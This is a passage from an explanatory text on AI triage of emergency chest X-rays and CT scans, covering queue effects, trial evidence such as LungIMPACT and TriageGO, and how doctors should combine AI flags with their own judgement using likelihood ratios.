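When the AI flags few patients, those it misses wait only slightly longer. The classifier in the earlier table of 1,000 X-rays flagged 93 and missed five of the 50 critical findings. Those five patients would wait 27 minutes instead of 25. Lowering the threshold to catch 48 of the 50 would raise the number of flags to about 191. Three more critical patients would then wait five minutes instead of 27, and each unflagged patient would wait two to three minutes longer. A hospital that uses flags only to reorder a list can therefore set a low threshold and accept many false alarms, as long as radiologists keep taking the flags seriously. The same threshold would be a poor choice if each flag took up a monitored bed.

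AI triage can delay care for patients with an urgent condition that no tool is designed to detect. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a queue of brain scans with two AI tools, one for blocked large arteries and one for subdural haemorrhage, which is bleeding just under the brain's outer lining. A third group of patients, who had bleeding around the brain for which there was no tool, waited considerably longer than they would have without any AI, while the time saved for the two targeted conditions barely changed. Measuring only the targeted conditions would have missed this delay.

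Some patients in the third group benefited from false alarms. As the subdural tool's threshold fell, it wrongly flagged more of their scans, which moved those scans up the queue. Similarly, Mrs Hale's X-ray reached the top of the list only because the software mistook a fold of skin for a collapsed lung.

Mastrianni and colleagues have no clinical data to check the simulation with several tools, although real data did support an earlier version with one. The direction of the effect hardly needs confirming, because it follows from the arithmetic of any shared queue, but its size at a particular hospital does. A hospital can estimate that size by entering its own arrival rates and reading times into the simulation software, which is free to download.

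One simple safeguard is a limit on how long any X-ray can wait. *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes a simulation, based on data from a university hospital's radiology department, in which any X-ray that passed the limit moved to the front of the queue with the highest priority. The limit protects patients whose collapsed lung the AI missed, as well as those with a dissection, which the AI was not designed to detect. It also weakens the prioritisation if the limit is short and the list is long, because overdue normal X-rays then compete with newly flagged ones.

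Such a limit matters because averages hide the patients who wait longest. DI Europe's *AI-Driven Triage Shortens CT Delays for Urgent Emergency Cases* describes a Stanford simulation of the queue for emergency CT scans. Among scans with important findings, prioritisation raised the share with a result within an hour from 48% to 57%. Among the other scans, the median wait fell by about six minutes, but the 90th percentile, which one patient in ten exceeds, rose by more than 14 minutes.

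### Ranking without diagnosing first

A classifier usually outputs a finding, which the hospital's rules then turn into a priority. Singh, Gurvich and Van Mieghem argue in *Feature-Driven Priority Queuing* that the classification step discards useful information.

Suppose one X-ray has a 40% chance of showing a collapsed lung and a 60% chance of showing nothing, while another certainly shows pneumonia. Suppose also that each minute of waiting does 10 points of harm to a patient with a collapsed lung, 3 to one with pneumonia and 0 to a healthy patient. A system that ranks X-rays by their most likely diagnosis treats the first as normal and puts it behind the second. But the expected harm from waiting is 4 points a minute for the first X-ray (40% of 10) and 3 for the second, so the first should go ahead.

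Kellogg Insight's *How a Different AI Approach Can Cut the Queue* (2026) describes how three researchers trained the same kind of neural network in two ways on 112,120 chest X-rays. One version identified a condition and then looked up its urgency. The other learned to assign each X-ray directly to one of four queues, from critical to routine, to keep the total cost of waiting low. The direct version cut that cost by more than 30%. In theory the two methods are equally good only when the diagnosis is always right.

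The result comes from a simulated department, and the 30% depends on how heavily the researchers weighted urgent cases, but the reasoning applies beyond the simulation. Mrs Hale's score of 0.31 for a widened mediastinum was dropped because it fell below a threshold, even though a modest chance of aortic dissection can be more urgent than a strong chance of something mild. A hospital could set lower thresholds for the conditions in which delay does the most harm, without buying a new kind of model.

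With direct ranking, a radiologist who opens an X-ray marked "critical" with no named finding doesn't know what the software reacted to and cannot easily tell when it is mistaken. But the radiologist also has no suggested diagnosis to anchor on. A simulation that doesn't include radiologists cannot show which effect matters more.

### From a faster report to a faster diagnosis

All the figures so far measure the wait until a radiologist opens an image. Any benefit to the patient depends on what happens afterwards, and the largest trial of whether patients benefit had disappointing results.

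Woznitza, Smith and colleagues reported the LungIMPACT trial in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. The trial ran at five NHS trusts in England from July 2023 to December 2024, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*. All its patients came from general practice. The classifier analysed X-rays and made its results available every day, but the researchers randomly switched prioritisation on or off each day. The trial therefore tested the effect of reordering the X-rays, not whether seeing the AI's findings helps a radiologist.

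| Median time | Prioritisation on | Prioritisation off |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray to report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| X-ray to CT | 53 days | 53 days |
| X-ray to lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| X-ray to treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Across 93,326 X-rays, reports came 13 hours sooner, but no other outcome changed appreciably. The CT result is quite precise, since the data are compatible with anything from a 7% reduction in waiting time to a 2% increase. The result for diagnosis is much less precise because only 558 patients turned out to have lung cancer, and a difference of about 16% in either direction remains possible. The 13-hour figure may also overstate the software's benefit. Reports took more than a day, so X-rays from "on" and "off" days must often have been on the same list, and some of the gain may have come from delaying the "off" X-rays.

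In a statement that accompanied the trial, UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer*, Woznitza blames the steps after the report. Somebody has to tell the patient, book the CT scan and find a place in a clinic. The national standard is a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 patients in the trial had one that quickly. Saving half a day on the report makes little difference when the wait is several weeks.

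Interim results had looked better. AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing*, an account of a conference talk by Woznitza, reported a median time to CT of 27 days with prioritisation and 32 without, a statistically significant difference based on 2,750 scans. That difference had disappeared by the time the trial had 13,347 scans, which is a reason for hospitals to be cautious about judging a new tool by its first few months.

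Woznitza and colleagues conclude that services like these should not use AI to prioritise the list. That conclusion does not transfer directly to emergency departments. A patient with suspected lung cancer goes home and waits for an appointment, whereas Mrs Hale is already in the building, near a CT scanner that runs all night, so the step after the report can be very quick. But the emergency doctor has often already acted on the X-ray, in which case a faster report may change little. Before installing a flag, a department can check what the next step is, who would take it, and whether that person could start sooner.

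### Choosing where to treat the patient

If an X-ray is in the wrong place in the reading queue, a radiologist corrects the error by reading it when its turn comes. A patient wrongly sent to a fast-track area stays there until somebody reconsiders the decision, and little in that area prompts staff to do so. Wrongly sending a patient to a monitored bed does that patient little harm, but it fills a bed that somebody else may need.

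Most of the evidence on this option comes from TriageGO, which turns a patient's predicted risks into a recommended triage level. Each hospital's version is fitted to that hospital's past patients. The explanation beside the recommendation is based on Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs according to how much each one moved it. The explanation therefore describes how the model calculated its prediction but gives no independent evidence that the recommended level is right.

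Taylor, Chmura and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, published in *NEJM AI*, studied 174,648 visits to three departments in one American health system. They compared the 180 days before each department adopted TriageGO with 180 days afterwards. The levels that nurses assigned shifted markedly, as the figures in Levin and colleagues' later economic analysis show:

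| Triage level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4–5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |

The share of patients needing critical care who were correctly identified rose from 78.8% to 83.1%, while the share of all patients placed in the top two levels fell slightly. Both changes would be expected if sorting had improved. Identification of patients who needed emergency surgery did not improve. The median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292, and after adjusting for other changes, the researchers attributed about 16 of those 19 minutes to TriageGO.

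The shorter stays make sense, because patients at levels 4 and 5 can often avoid the wait for a bed. In the Californian study, nurses using the Emergency Severity Index had overtriaged more than a quarter of patients, so many of the patients TriageGO moved down probably belonged at the lower levels. But the extra share at levels 4 and 5 comes to about 10,500 visits in the second period. If one in 500 of those moves were a serious mistake, about 20 patients would be affected, far too few to change the median stay. To find them, reviewers would have to check which low-urgency patients later went to intensive care or came back within days.

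This before-and-after comparison included no departments without the software, so it cannot separate the software's effect from that of other changes. The three departments adopted it between May 2021 and April 2023, when emergency departments were still recovering from the pandemic. Visits rose by 9.6%, and Levin and colleagues treat this increase as capacity created by shorter stays. But a full department that shortens its stays by 5 or 6% makes room for only about 5 or 6% more patients, so at least some of the increase probably had another cause. The manufacturer funded the study, and several employees of its parent group, Danaher, co-wrote the economic analysis.

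The hospital also has a financial interest in the decision, because a department that moves patients faster can treat more of them. Levin and colleagues estimate the extra operating margin at $12.6 million if most of the hospital's costs are fixed, or $0.9 million if every additional visit costs as much as the average one. Because the hospital gains under both assumptions when the fast-track area grows, it needs someone without a stake in that gain to count the patients who should not have gone there.

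A triage level is only an indirect guide to where a patient should go, because it mixes danger with expected workload. Feizi and colleagues instead built a model that predicts whether an arriving patient needs a bed. HealthDay's *Protocol IDs Patients Who Can Be Treated While Seated in the ED* (2026) reports that a hospital that sent patients to beds or chairs on this basis shortened the average stay by 11 minutes, or 4.2%. This is close to the TriageGO result and, like the work on direct ranking, supports the view that a model is more useful when it predicts what staff have to decide.

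### An 18,000-patient comparison in Istanbul

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) makes the most dramatic claims for AI triage. At a state hospital in Istanbul that receives about 3,000 emergency visits a day, nurses triaged three groups of 6,000 patients, one with Infermedica, one with the Emergency Severity Index and one with the Manchester system. Infermedica, a commercial system, asks for one to three symptoms, asks follow-up questions and suggests a category. The average wait to see a doctor was 15 minutes with Infermedica, 25 with the index and 35 with Manchester. Complications affected 4.4%, 7.2% and 10.3% of patients, respectively. The adjusted odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with Manchester.

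These differences are too large to take at face value. The hospital excluded patients who needed immediate life-saving treatment, so the study left out the deaths that better triage could most plausibly prevent. The groups also seem to have differed from the start. Researchers rated every patient's condition as good, moderate or poor, using a common standard meant to be independent of the triage method. They rated 20% of the Manchester group as poor, compared with 10% of the Infermedica group. Random allocation of 6,000 patients to each group would almost never produce such a gap. Boğa describes the allocation as randomised but also calls the study observational, and warns against drawing causal conclusions from it.

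Even if the allocation was fair, the waiting times may be misleading, because patients in all three groups were waiting for the same doctors at the same time. As with the reading list, a system that moved its own patients forward would have pushed the others back, and the gap between them would exaggerate what the hospital could gain by using Infermedica for everyone. LungIMPACT reduced but did not remove this problem by switching prioritisation on or off for whole days.

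Other results are odd. On a ten-point satisfaction scale, no Infermedica patient scored their care below 8 and no Manchester patient scored it above 8, although 12,800 people answered the survey. The 0.93% rate of triage errors with Infermedica comes from a review of 300 charts, so it represents fewer than three charts. The study gives a hospital no sound reason to prefer one triage system to another, and its size does not make it more credible.

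### Postponing or omitting the reading

Flagging the worst X-rays and setting aside the normal ones both reorder the list, but they suit different software settings. In the year-long British trial of Annalise, the software labelled 80% of X-rays abnormal and 20% normal. If the radiologist in the queue example read all the X-rays labelled abnormal first, those X-rays would wait 12.5 minutes on average, half as long as before, while those labelled normal would wait 75 minutes.

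With eleven X-rays an hour instead of ten, the bottom group's average wait rises from 75 minutes to nearly three and a half hours, because the radiologist rarely clears everything ahead of it. Normal X-rays meant to be read later the same day can end up being read the next day without anyone having decided to delay them. The limit on waiting time therefore matters much more here than when the software flags only one X-ray in ten.

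In the British trial, radiologists had reported a clinically significant abnormality in about one in 400 of the cases that the AI labelled normal. If the hospital postpones reading cases with a normal label, these patients get the right report late. In an emergency department, many of them will have gone home by then, so the hospital also needs a reliable way to call them back.

If the hospital omits the radiologist's reading of X-rays that the software labels normal, nobody reports the abnormalities that the software missed. Other patients' reports arrive only slightly sooner in return for this extra risk. Removing two of the ten X-rays each hour cuts the wait for the other eight to 10 minutes, only 2.5 minutes less than if the radiologist had left the two until last. Omission does save labour. At five minutes each, the 12,422 X-rays that the software labelled normal in the British trial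 would take a radiologist about 1,000 hours to read, but radiologists had caught 31 significant abnormalities among them. Omitting those readings would therefore miss roughly one significant abnormality for every 33 hours saved, or for fewer hours if normal X-rays are quicker to read than most.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what the radiologist would otherwise do with the 33 hours, and on whether anyone else looks at the image. The emergency doctor usually does, but with the software's normal label in view. LungIMPACT gives some idea of how much a second miss could delay diagnosis. Patients with lung cancer were diagnosed after a median of 38 days when both the software and the radiologist judged the X-ray abnormal, and 177 days when both judged it normal, according to UCLH BRC. If the software's normal label replaced the radiologist's reading, some cancers that only a radiologist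 would have spotted could also be diagnosed late.

Radiologists make mistakes too. In 53 of the patients with cancer, the software had labelled the X-ray abnormal but the radiologist's report had not, and these patients waited a median of 106 days. The software and the report disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, 30% of all those in the trial, and expert reviewers found something that needed action in 6,750 of them. A hospital with spare radiologist time might do better to use it on disagreements like these than on a second look at X-rays that both had called normal, though radiologists would still have to read the X-rays labelled normal to find the disagreements.

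A regional hospital in Spain tested its software on 1,000 emergency X-rays before introducing it and found that nodules and masses in the mediastinum often produced an uncertain result. AuntMinnieEurope's *SERAM 2026* reports the team's advice to treat such a result as a prompt for review, never as a negative. Clinicians can easily miss this distinction if the hospital's worklist can display only "flagged" and "not flagged". After the software was introduced, referrals to lung specialists fell from 5.5% to 4.2% of X-rays, while the use of chest CT stayed level. This may mean fewer needless referrals, but a comparison of two five-month periods cannot show whether the patients who went without a referral needed one.

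Errors are also more likely in some cases than in others. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can assist in triaging abnormal chest x-rays* includes a case from a 2019 study in which the software overlooked consolidation (airless, often infected lung) because it was behind the heart, and ranked the X-ray as normal. A department that postpones or omits readings could make an exception for patients in whom a hidden abnormality is most likely or most dangerous, such as those with an unexplained fever or with sudden chest pain like Mrs Hale's.

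### What the US device class allows

American regulations classify this kind of software as "radiological computer aided triage and notification software", a Class II (moderate-risk) device type with its own evidence requirements. One example is CuraRad-ICH, named in an FDA clearance letter (2020).

The official definition, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, limits such software to notifying designated clinicians that a time-sensitive image is ready for review. The software does not mark or highlight any part of the original image or remove cases from the reading queue. It runs alongside the usual standard of care, which remains the default for every patient.

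Reordering a list fits this definition, but omitting a reading does not. Postponing a reading is harder to classify. Any reordering delays some X-rays, but a rule that delays an X-ray because the software found nothing treats the absence of a notification as a finding, and the definition covers only notifications. Moving a patient to a monitored bed is a clinician's decision, which a notification may properly prompt. A protocol that moved every flagged patient automatically would use the flag for a purpose the definition does not mention. TriageGO falls outside the class because it uses arrival data and processes no images.

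The class also affects what evidence manufacturers collect. They have to report the algorithm's accuracy and its "triage effectiveness". The regulation's example of effectiveness, given in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, is a shorter time until clinicians review the prioritised images. The software in LungIMPACT would have done well by that measure because reports came 13 hours sooner, but patients did not get their CT scans any earlier.

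## Working out how far an AI result should move a diagnosis

When Mrs Hale's doctor opens her X-ray and sees a flag for pneumothorax, he should take some notice of it, because the hospital has measured how often the tool is right. But he can also give the flag much more weight than he should. How much it should change his judgement depends on the tool's accuracy and on how likely a pneumothorax was before he saw the flag. The calculation is short enough to do by hand.

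### From a flag to a probability

Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax. The pre-test probability, or the chance of disease before the AI result, is then 2%. A pneumothorax classifier with the same 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity as the one in the earlier table of 1,000 X-rays would flag 67 patients, of whom 18 (27%) have a pneumothorax. Of the 933 patients it would label normal, two (0.2%) have one.

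Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, works for any starting probability. It is simplest to use with odds, which compare the number of patients who have the disease with the number who don't, here 20 to 980. The AI flags 90% of patients with the disease and 5% of those without it, so a flag multiplies the odds by 90 ÷ 5, or 18. This multiplier is the likelihood ratio of a flag. The AI labels 10% of patients with the disease and 95% of those without it as normal, so the likelihood ratio of a normal label is 10 ÷ 95, or about 0.105.

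Odds = probability ÷ (1 − probability)

Likelihood ratio of a flag = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

Likelihood ratio of a normal label = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

Odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

*Bayesian Diagnosis of Occlusion Myocardial Infarction*, which applies the same steps to suspected heart attacks, warns against multiplying a probability directly by the ratio. Here, 2% × 18 would give 36% instead of the correct 27%, and 40% × 18 would give 720%.

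Suppose the next patient is a tall young man with sudden pain on one side of his chest and faint breath sounds there, and the doctor puts the chance of a pneumothorax at 40%. The odds are 0.667. A flag raises the odds to 12, or a probability of 92%. A normal label lowers them to 0.07, or 6.6%. So about one in 15 patients like him has a pneumothorax despite a normal label, compared with one in 470 patients whose initial probability was 2%.

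A likelihood ratio of 18 is only an illustration, and real ones vary widely. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy of radiomics, deep learning, and hybrid AI*, a review of software that judges whether hazy lung nodules are invasive, found 6.0 for a positive result and 0.22 for a negative one. In the Turkish comparison by Damar and Yaman, the AI flagged 59 of 65 pneumothoraces and wrongly flagged 2 of the other 855 patients, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 390 for a positive result. Because that estimate depends on only two false positives, the specificity is uncertain, and the ratio could be anywhere from about 110 to 900.

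A flag also groups together very different scores. Mrs Hale's 0.62 was not far above the threshold of 0.50. If 6% of patients with a pneumothorax and 3% of patients without one score between 0.50 and 0.70, a score in that range has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises her probability of a pneumothorax from 2% to only 4%. If 84% of patients with a pneumothorax and 2% of those without one score above 0.70, a score in that higher range has a ratio of 42 and would raise her probability to 46%. The ratio of 18 for "flagged" is a weighted average across the two ranges. A hospital that can see the scores can calculate a separate ratio for each range, although Damar and Yaman could not do so below the threshold because they had no access to scores of 50 or less out of 100.

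The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same whatever the doctor already knows about the patient. *Prior-informed machine learning for clinically interpretable medical diagnosis*, which uses Bayes' rule to combine clinical information with AI output, states this assumption and argues that it is plausible where the two capture different aspects of a disease. The assumption is less plausible for a collapsed lung. The Tokyo classifier found 97% of large pneumothoraces but 45% of small ones, so if the doctor suspects a small one, a normal label is much weaker evidence. With a sensitivity of 45% and the same 95% specificity, a normal label would lower a 40% probability only to 28%.

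### Whether the new probability changes anything

A result can change the probability of a disease a great deal without changing what the doctor does. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, divided the range of probabilities into three zones. Below the "testing threshold", the doctor withholds treatment and doesn't test. Above the "test-treatment threshold", the doctor treats without testing. A test is worth doing only between the two, where its result can determine whether the doctor treats. An AI label differs from the tests they had in mind because it arrives whether or not anyone asked for it, but it too affects the doctor's decision only if it moves the probability across a threshold.

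The thresholds come from weighing benefit against harm. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the classic formula for the probability above which treatment is worthwhile:

Threshold = 1 ÷ (1 + benefit ÷ harm)

The benefit is how much treatment helps a patient who has the disease, and the harm is how much it hurts a patient who doesn't. The same formula works for ordering a CT scan. If the benefit of scanning a patient with a pneumothorax is 19 times the harm of scanning a patient without one, the threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. Suppose the doctor would also treat without waiting for a scan if the probability passed 90%.

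| Before the AI result | After a flag | After a normal label |
|---|---|---|
| 2%: no scan | 27%: scan | 0.2%: no scan |
| 10%: scan | 67%: scan | 1.2%: no scan |
| 40%: scan | 92%: treat at once | 6.6%: scan |

Only a flag can change the plan for the patient at 2%, while the patient at 10% can avoid a scan if the AI labels him normal, and a flag would not change his plan. A normal label for the patient at 40% produces the largest fall in the table, more than 33 percentage points, but even so that patient still needs the scan.

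Dividing the odds at the threshold by each likelihood ratio gives the limits of the range in which the AI can affect a decision. At the 5% threshold the odds are 1 to 19, and dividing them by 18 and by 0.105 gives limits of about 0.3% and 33% when converted to probabilities. Outside that range, no result from this tool should change whether the patient has a scan. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains how Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds follow from a single treatment threshold in a similar way.

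This also makes rough guesses more tolerable. A doctor who can't tell whether the chance was 1% or 5% before the flag will end up at 15% or 49% after it, but either is high enough to justify a scan.

Patients can reasonably have different thresholds. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for how heavily the person deciding weighs the harms. If the young man minds an unnecessary scan twice as much as the doctor assumed, the ratio of benefit to harm falls from 19 to 9.5 and his threshold rises to 9.5%. He would then not be scanned if a normal label left his probability of disease at 6.6%. Djulbegovic and colleagues also note that clinicians have not used the threshold model widely, because its thresholds have often looked implausible compared with what doctors do. Since the benefits and harms are hard to estimate, the model is more useful for revealing disagreements than for resolving them.

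For Mrs Hale, the calculation for a second disease matters more. Suppose her doctor had put pneumothorax at 2% and aortic dissection at 3%. The flag raises the chance of pneumothorax to 27%, so the combined chance of everything else falls from 98% to 73%. If patients with a dissection are no more or less likely to get a false flag than other patients without a pneumothorax, her chance of a dissection falls from 3% to about 2.2%. Pneumothorax is now much more likely than dissection, but the case for looking at her aorta is almost as strong as before.

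### When a second reading adds little

A negative finding from both the software and the doctor is less reassuring if they tend to miss the same patients.

Of 1,000 patients like the young man, 400 would have a pneumothorax. The software labels 610 of the 1,000 X-rays normal, 40 of them wrongly. A doctor with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95% then reads those 610. If his errors are independent of the software's, he misses 30% of the 40, or 12, and correctly clears about 542 of the 570 healthy patients. After two negative readings, the chance of a pneumothorax is 12 in 554, or 2.2%.

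But suppose he misses 90% of the pneumothoraces that the software missed, because the same features made them hard for both to detect. He then misses 36 of the 40, and the chance of a pneumothorax when both readings are negative is 36 in 578, or 6.2%. The software's label alone had already lowered it to 6.6%, so his reading has added almost nothing. His overall sensitivity would still be 70%, and neither reader's published accuracy would reveal that he misses most of the cases the software misses.

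The Mardin data show surprisingly little tendency for the doctor and the AI to miss the same abnormalities, given that both read the same images. Across all eight findings, there were 123 joint misses, compared with about 133 expected if their errors were unrelated. The doctor missed one of the six pneumothoraces that the AI missed. He also missed 22 of the 36 nodules or masses that the AI missed (61%), but his miss rate was higher, at 71%, for those the AI found.

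The true overlap may be larger, because the study included only patients who had a CT scan, and patients with a finding that both readers missed are the least likely to get one. A hospital that wants to rely on two negative readings has to measure the overlap among its own readers, separately for each finding, using a reference test that does not depend on either reading.

### Counting one result twice

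Dependence is complete when one piece of evidence exists only because of another. For example, a hospital might send patients to the fast-track area if the classifier labels their X-ray normal. The young man's doctor there would see the normal label, and might also take his placement as a sign that somebody thought him well enough for fast-track. The placement adds no further evidence, because it was based on the label.

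The normal label lowers the patient's probability of pneumothorax from 40% to 6.6%. His placement in fast-track should not lower it further, because every patient with a normal label goes there, whether or not they have a pneumothorax. Once the doctor knows the label, the placement has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the doctor treats it as a second, equally good piece of evidence and multiplies the odds by 0.105 again, the result is 0.7%, well below the threshold for a scan, although the correct figure of 6.6% is above it.

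The same mistake can also make an estimate too high. Staff moved Mrs Hale to a monitored bed because of the flag. If her doctor starts at 2% and counts the flag and the bed as separate evidence, he reaches 87% instead of 27%.

A patient's placement can provide information of its own. If a nurse chose fast-track partly because the patient walked in chatting and breathing easily, that observation has its own likelihood ratio, and the doctor should use it. The doctor therefore needs to know why the patient was placed there. The same is true of a triage level. If a nurse accepts the software's recommendation of level 3 without forming her own view, the record appears to contain two opinions but contains only the software's.

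### How radiologists combined AI results with their own

Bayes' rule sets out how doctors should revise a diagnosis after seeing an AI result. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, first reported in 2023, that tested how radiologists used such results. In it, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The AI was CheXpert, a classifier from 2019. Sometimes the radiologists saw its probability for each finding, sometimes the patient's clinical history, sometimes both and sometimes neither. Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference answers.

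The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18% but did not improve their average accuracy. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule with adjustable weights. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition:

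log(odds after) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI result) + *d* × log(odds from own reading)

Someone who updates correctly has *b* and *d* both equal to 1. The radiologists gave their own reading close to full weight (*d* = 0.88) but gave the AI's result much less (*b* = 0.26). At that weight, an AI flag with a likelihood ratio of 18 would have the force of one with a ratio of about 2. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. Ignorance of the tool doesn't seem to explain it, since the radiologists had studied its performance figures and 50 example cases, and only 16% of those surveyed thought it inaccurate.

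Neglect alone can't explain the results, though. A radiologist who adjusts too little in the right direction still improves, but these radiologists got worse whenever the AI's prediction was in the uncertain middle range. In the model that best fitted their behaviour, they made a second error by treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading.

Suppose a finding is present in 10% of X-rays and the AI gives one X-ray a 30% chance of showing it. With no other information, that is evidence for the finding. But suppose the radiologist has already noticed a faint shadow and included it in their estimate. If the AI usually gives a higher figure when a shadow like that is the finding, its 30% is evidence against the finding. In the experiment, radiologists on average raised their own estimates when the AI's prediction lay between 20% and 60%, although correct updating would have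 lowered them.

By the researchers' classification, treating the two readings as independent pointed the radiologist in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments, and accuracy fell in that group. In another 25% the AI helped considerably, and in the rest it did slight harm. Overall, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Giving the AI slightly less weight in every case to allow for overlap doesn't solve the problem, because in some cases the right adjustment is in the opposite direction.

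Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, most X-rays should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. That is a strong conclusion given that the reference standard was expert opinion and the radiologists worked remotely with an old classifier. Emergency doctors might well give the AI more weight, because they are usually less sure of their reading. The finding about overlap seems more reliable than the exact weights, since the radiologists' readings and the AI's predictions were clearly correlated even among X-rays with the same reference answer. This differs from the pattern in Mardin, but the doctor's "misses" there included findings that only CT could show.

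### Later tests of the same errors

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, ran a simpler version with 377 members of the public. Participants looked at photographs of faces and estimated the chance that each person was over 21. They then received an AI prediction, either "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could revise their estimate. The AI was right 76% of the time and the participants 61%. By the same weighted formula, they too gave the AI less weight (0.51) than their own judgement (0.78).

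An "over 21" result from this AI had a likelihood ratio of 2.75, so it should raise an estimate of 50% to 73%, but an estimate of 5% to only 13%. Participants did roughly the reverse, revising their estimates most when the AI contradicted a confident view and much less when they were unsure. A one-parameter rule fitted the average behaviour well. Under this rule, participants keep their estimate if the AI agrees with them and move it a bit more than halfway to 50% if it disagrees. An estimate of 5% therefore rises to 30%, while an estimate of 50% doesn't change.

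Doctors reading X-rays may not behave like people guessing ages online, but Kovach and colleagues re-examined the radiologists' data and found suggestive signs of the same pattern when the AI was fairly certain. If this pattern carries over to emergency departments, a doctor who had hardly considered a pneumothorax would overreact to a flag, while one who was undecided would give it too little weight, even though the flag is most useful to that doctor.

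Kovach and colleagues also told about half of the participants how accurate the AI was, including how often it said "over 21" for people who were over 21 and for people who weren't. This made no real difference to how they updated, perhaps partly because their beliefs about its accuracy were already roughly right on average. Even someone who calculates perfectly will get the correct answer from overall accuracy rates only if the AI's errors are unrelated to what that person has already seen in the picture. A doctor needs to know the tool's accuracy among X-rays that look to him like the one he is reading, and manufacturers don't supply that.

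The underweighting may have little to do with the advice coming from a machine. Kovach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people also gave too little weight to advice from other people. They also found, in data from another experiment that labelled identical advice as human or AI, that people revised their estimates in much the same way under either label.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked again at all 227 radiologists, this time across 15 findings. Average accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more from the AI. That makes sense, because a radiologist who overrates his own reading combines the AI's result with odds that were already wrong. The association is small, about half a percentage point for a typical difference between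 radiologists, and it is not statistically significant under some other reasonable measures of confidence. It also doesn't show that training doctors to judge their own accuracy would help them use AI.

### What doctors assume about the tool's accuracy

A likelihood ratio doesn't help a doctor who misjudges how good the tool is. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tested whether asking doctors to judge the AI would improve their diagnoses. Trust calibration means adjusting one's trust in a system to match its reliability. Twenty Japanese physicians each read 20 written cases, each with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, and had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses. Ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought each list included the correct diagnosis.

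The correct diagnosis was on the list in half of the cases, and the physicians who had to judge whether it was there said yes about three times in four. They said yes 87% of the time when it was there and 64% of the time when it wasn't. Calculated the same way as for a flag, the likelihood ratio of a physician's "yes" was 87 ÷ 64, or about 1.4, so their approval was almost useless as a guide to whether the list contained the correct diagnosis.

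Afterwards, the group that judged the AI's list estimated its accuracy at 72.5%. Its actual accuracy was 45.1% in the larger set of 381 cases from which the researchers drew the 20. The control group, which wasn't asked to judge the list, guessed 45%. Each group had only ten physicians, so the difference between their estimates could easily be chance. The same is true of their own diagnoses, of which 41.5% were correct in the group that judged the AI and 46% in the control group. The study therefore doesn't show that physicians in general overestimate AI, or that asking them to reflect makes it worse. It does suggest that asking physicians to judge an AI's output doesn't replace telling them how accurate the tool is. Neither group received any accuracy figures, and Sakamoto and colleagues say they would provide them next time.

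Together with the experiment on faces, this suggests that doctors who don't know a tool's accuracy may guess it badly, and that people who do know it may still not update their estimates correctly. A hospital could also display the result of the calculation, for instance that about 27 in 100 flagged patients with a 2% starting risk have a pneumothorax, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Telling an update from an anchor

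A doctor has sensibly taken the AI into account, rather than anchored on it, if his opinion shifts by as much as the information in the label justifies. If Mrs Hale's doctor thought a pneumothorax 2% likely before the flag and 27% likely after it, the shift is justified. He is giving the flag too much weight if he acts as though a pneumothorax were 80% likely, and neglecting it if he stays at 2%.

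Anchoring can also make a doctor give too little weight to evidence that arrives after the flag. Suppose he examines her lungs with ultrasound and sees no sign of a pneumothorax, a finding with a likelihood ratio of 0.1. The chance of a pneumothorax should fall from 27% to about 3.5%. Likelihood ratios can be multiplied in any order, so a doctor who did the ultrasound before seeing the flag should also finish at about 3.5%. If the doctor who saw the flag first finishes at 15%, the excess comes from the order of events, which is not evidence about her lung. Facts that weren't given to the tool, such as the pain that went through to her back, should also count for as much after the flag as they would have before it.

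Neither a single wrong diagnosis nor a fall in accuracy on cases where the AI was wrong is enough to show that a doctor anchored, although researchers often treat the fall in accuracy as the mark of automation bias. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians diagnosed 63% of such cases correctly on their own and 53% after seeing the AI's inaccurate predictions. Some of that loss would occur even if clinicians gave every prediction the right weight, because they would still do worse on cases chosen because the prediction was wrong, and would make up for it on the others. Evidence that the clinicians trusted the AI too much would have to show that they shifted their judgement further than its overall record justified.

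## Assessing a patient who arrives already labelled

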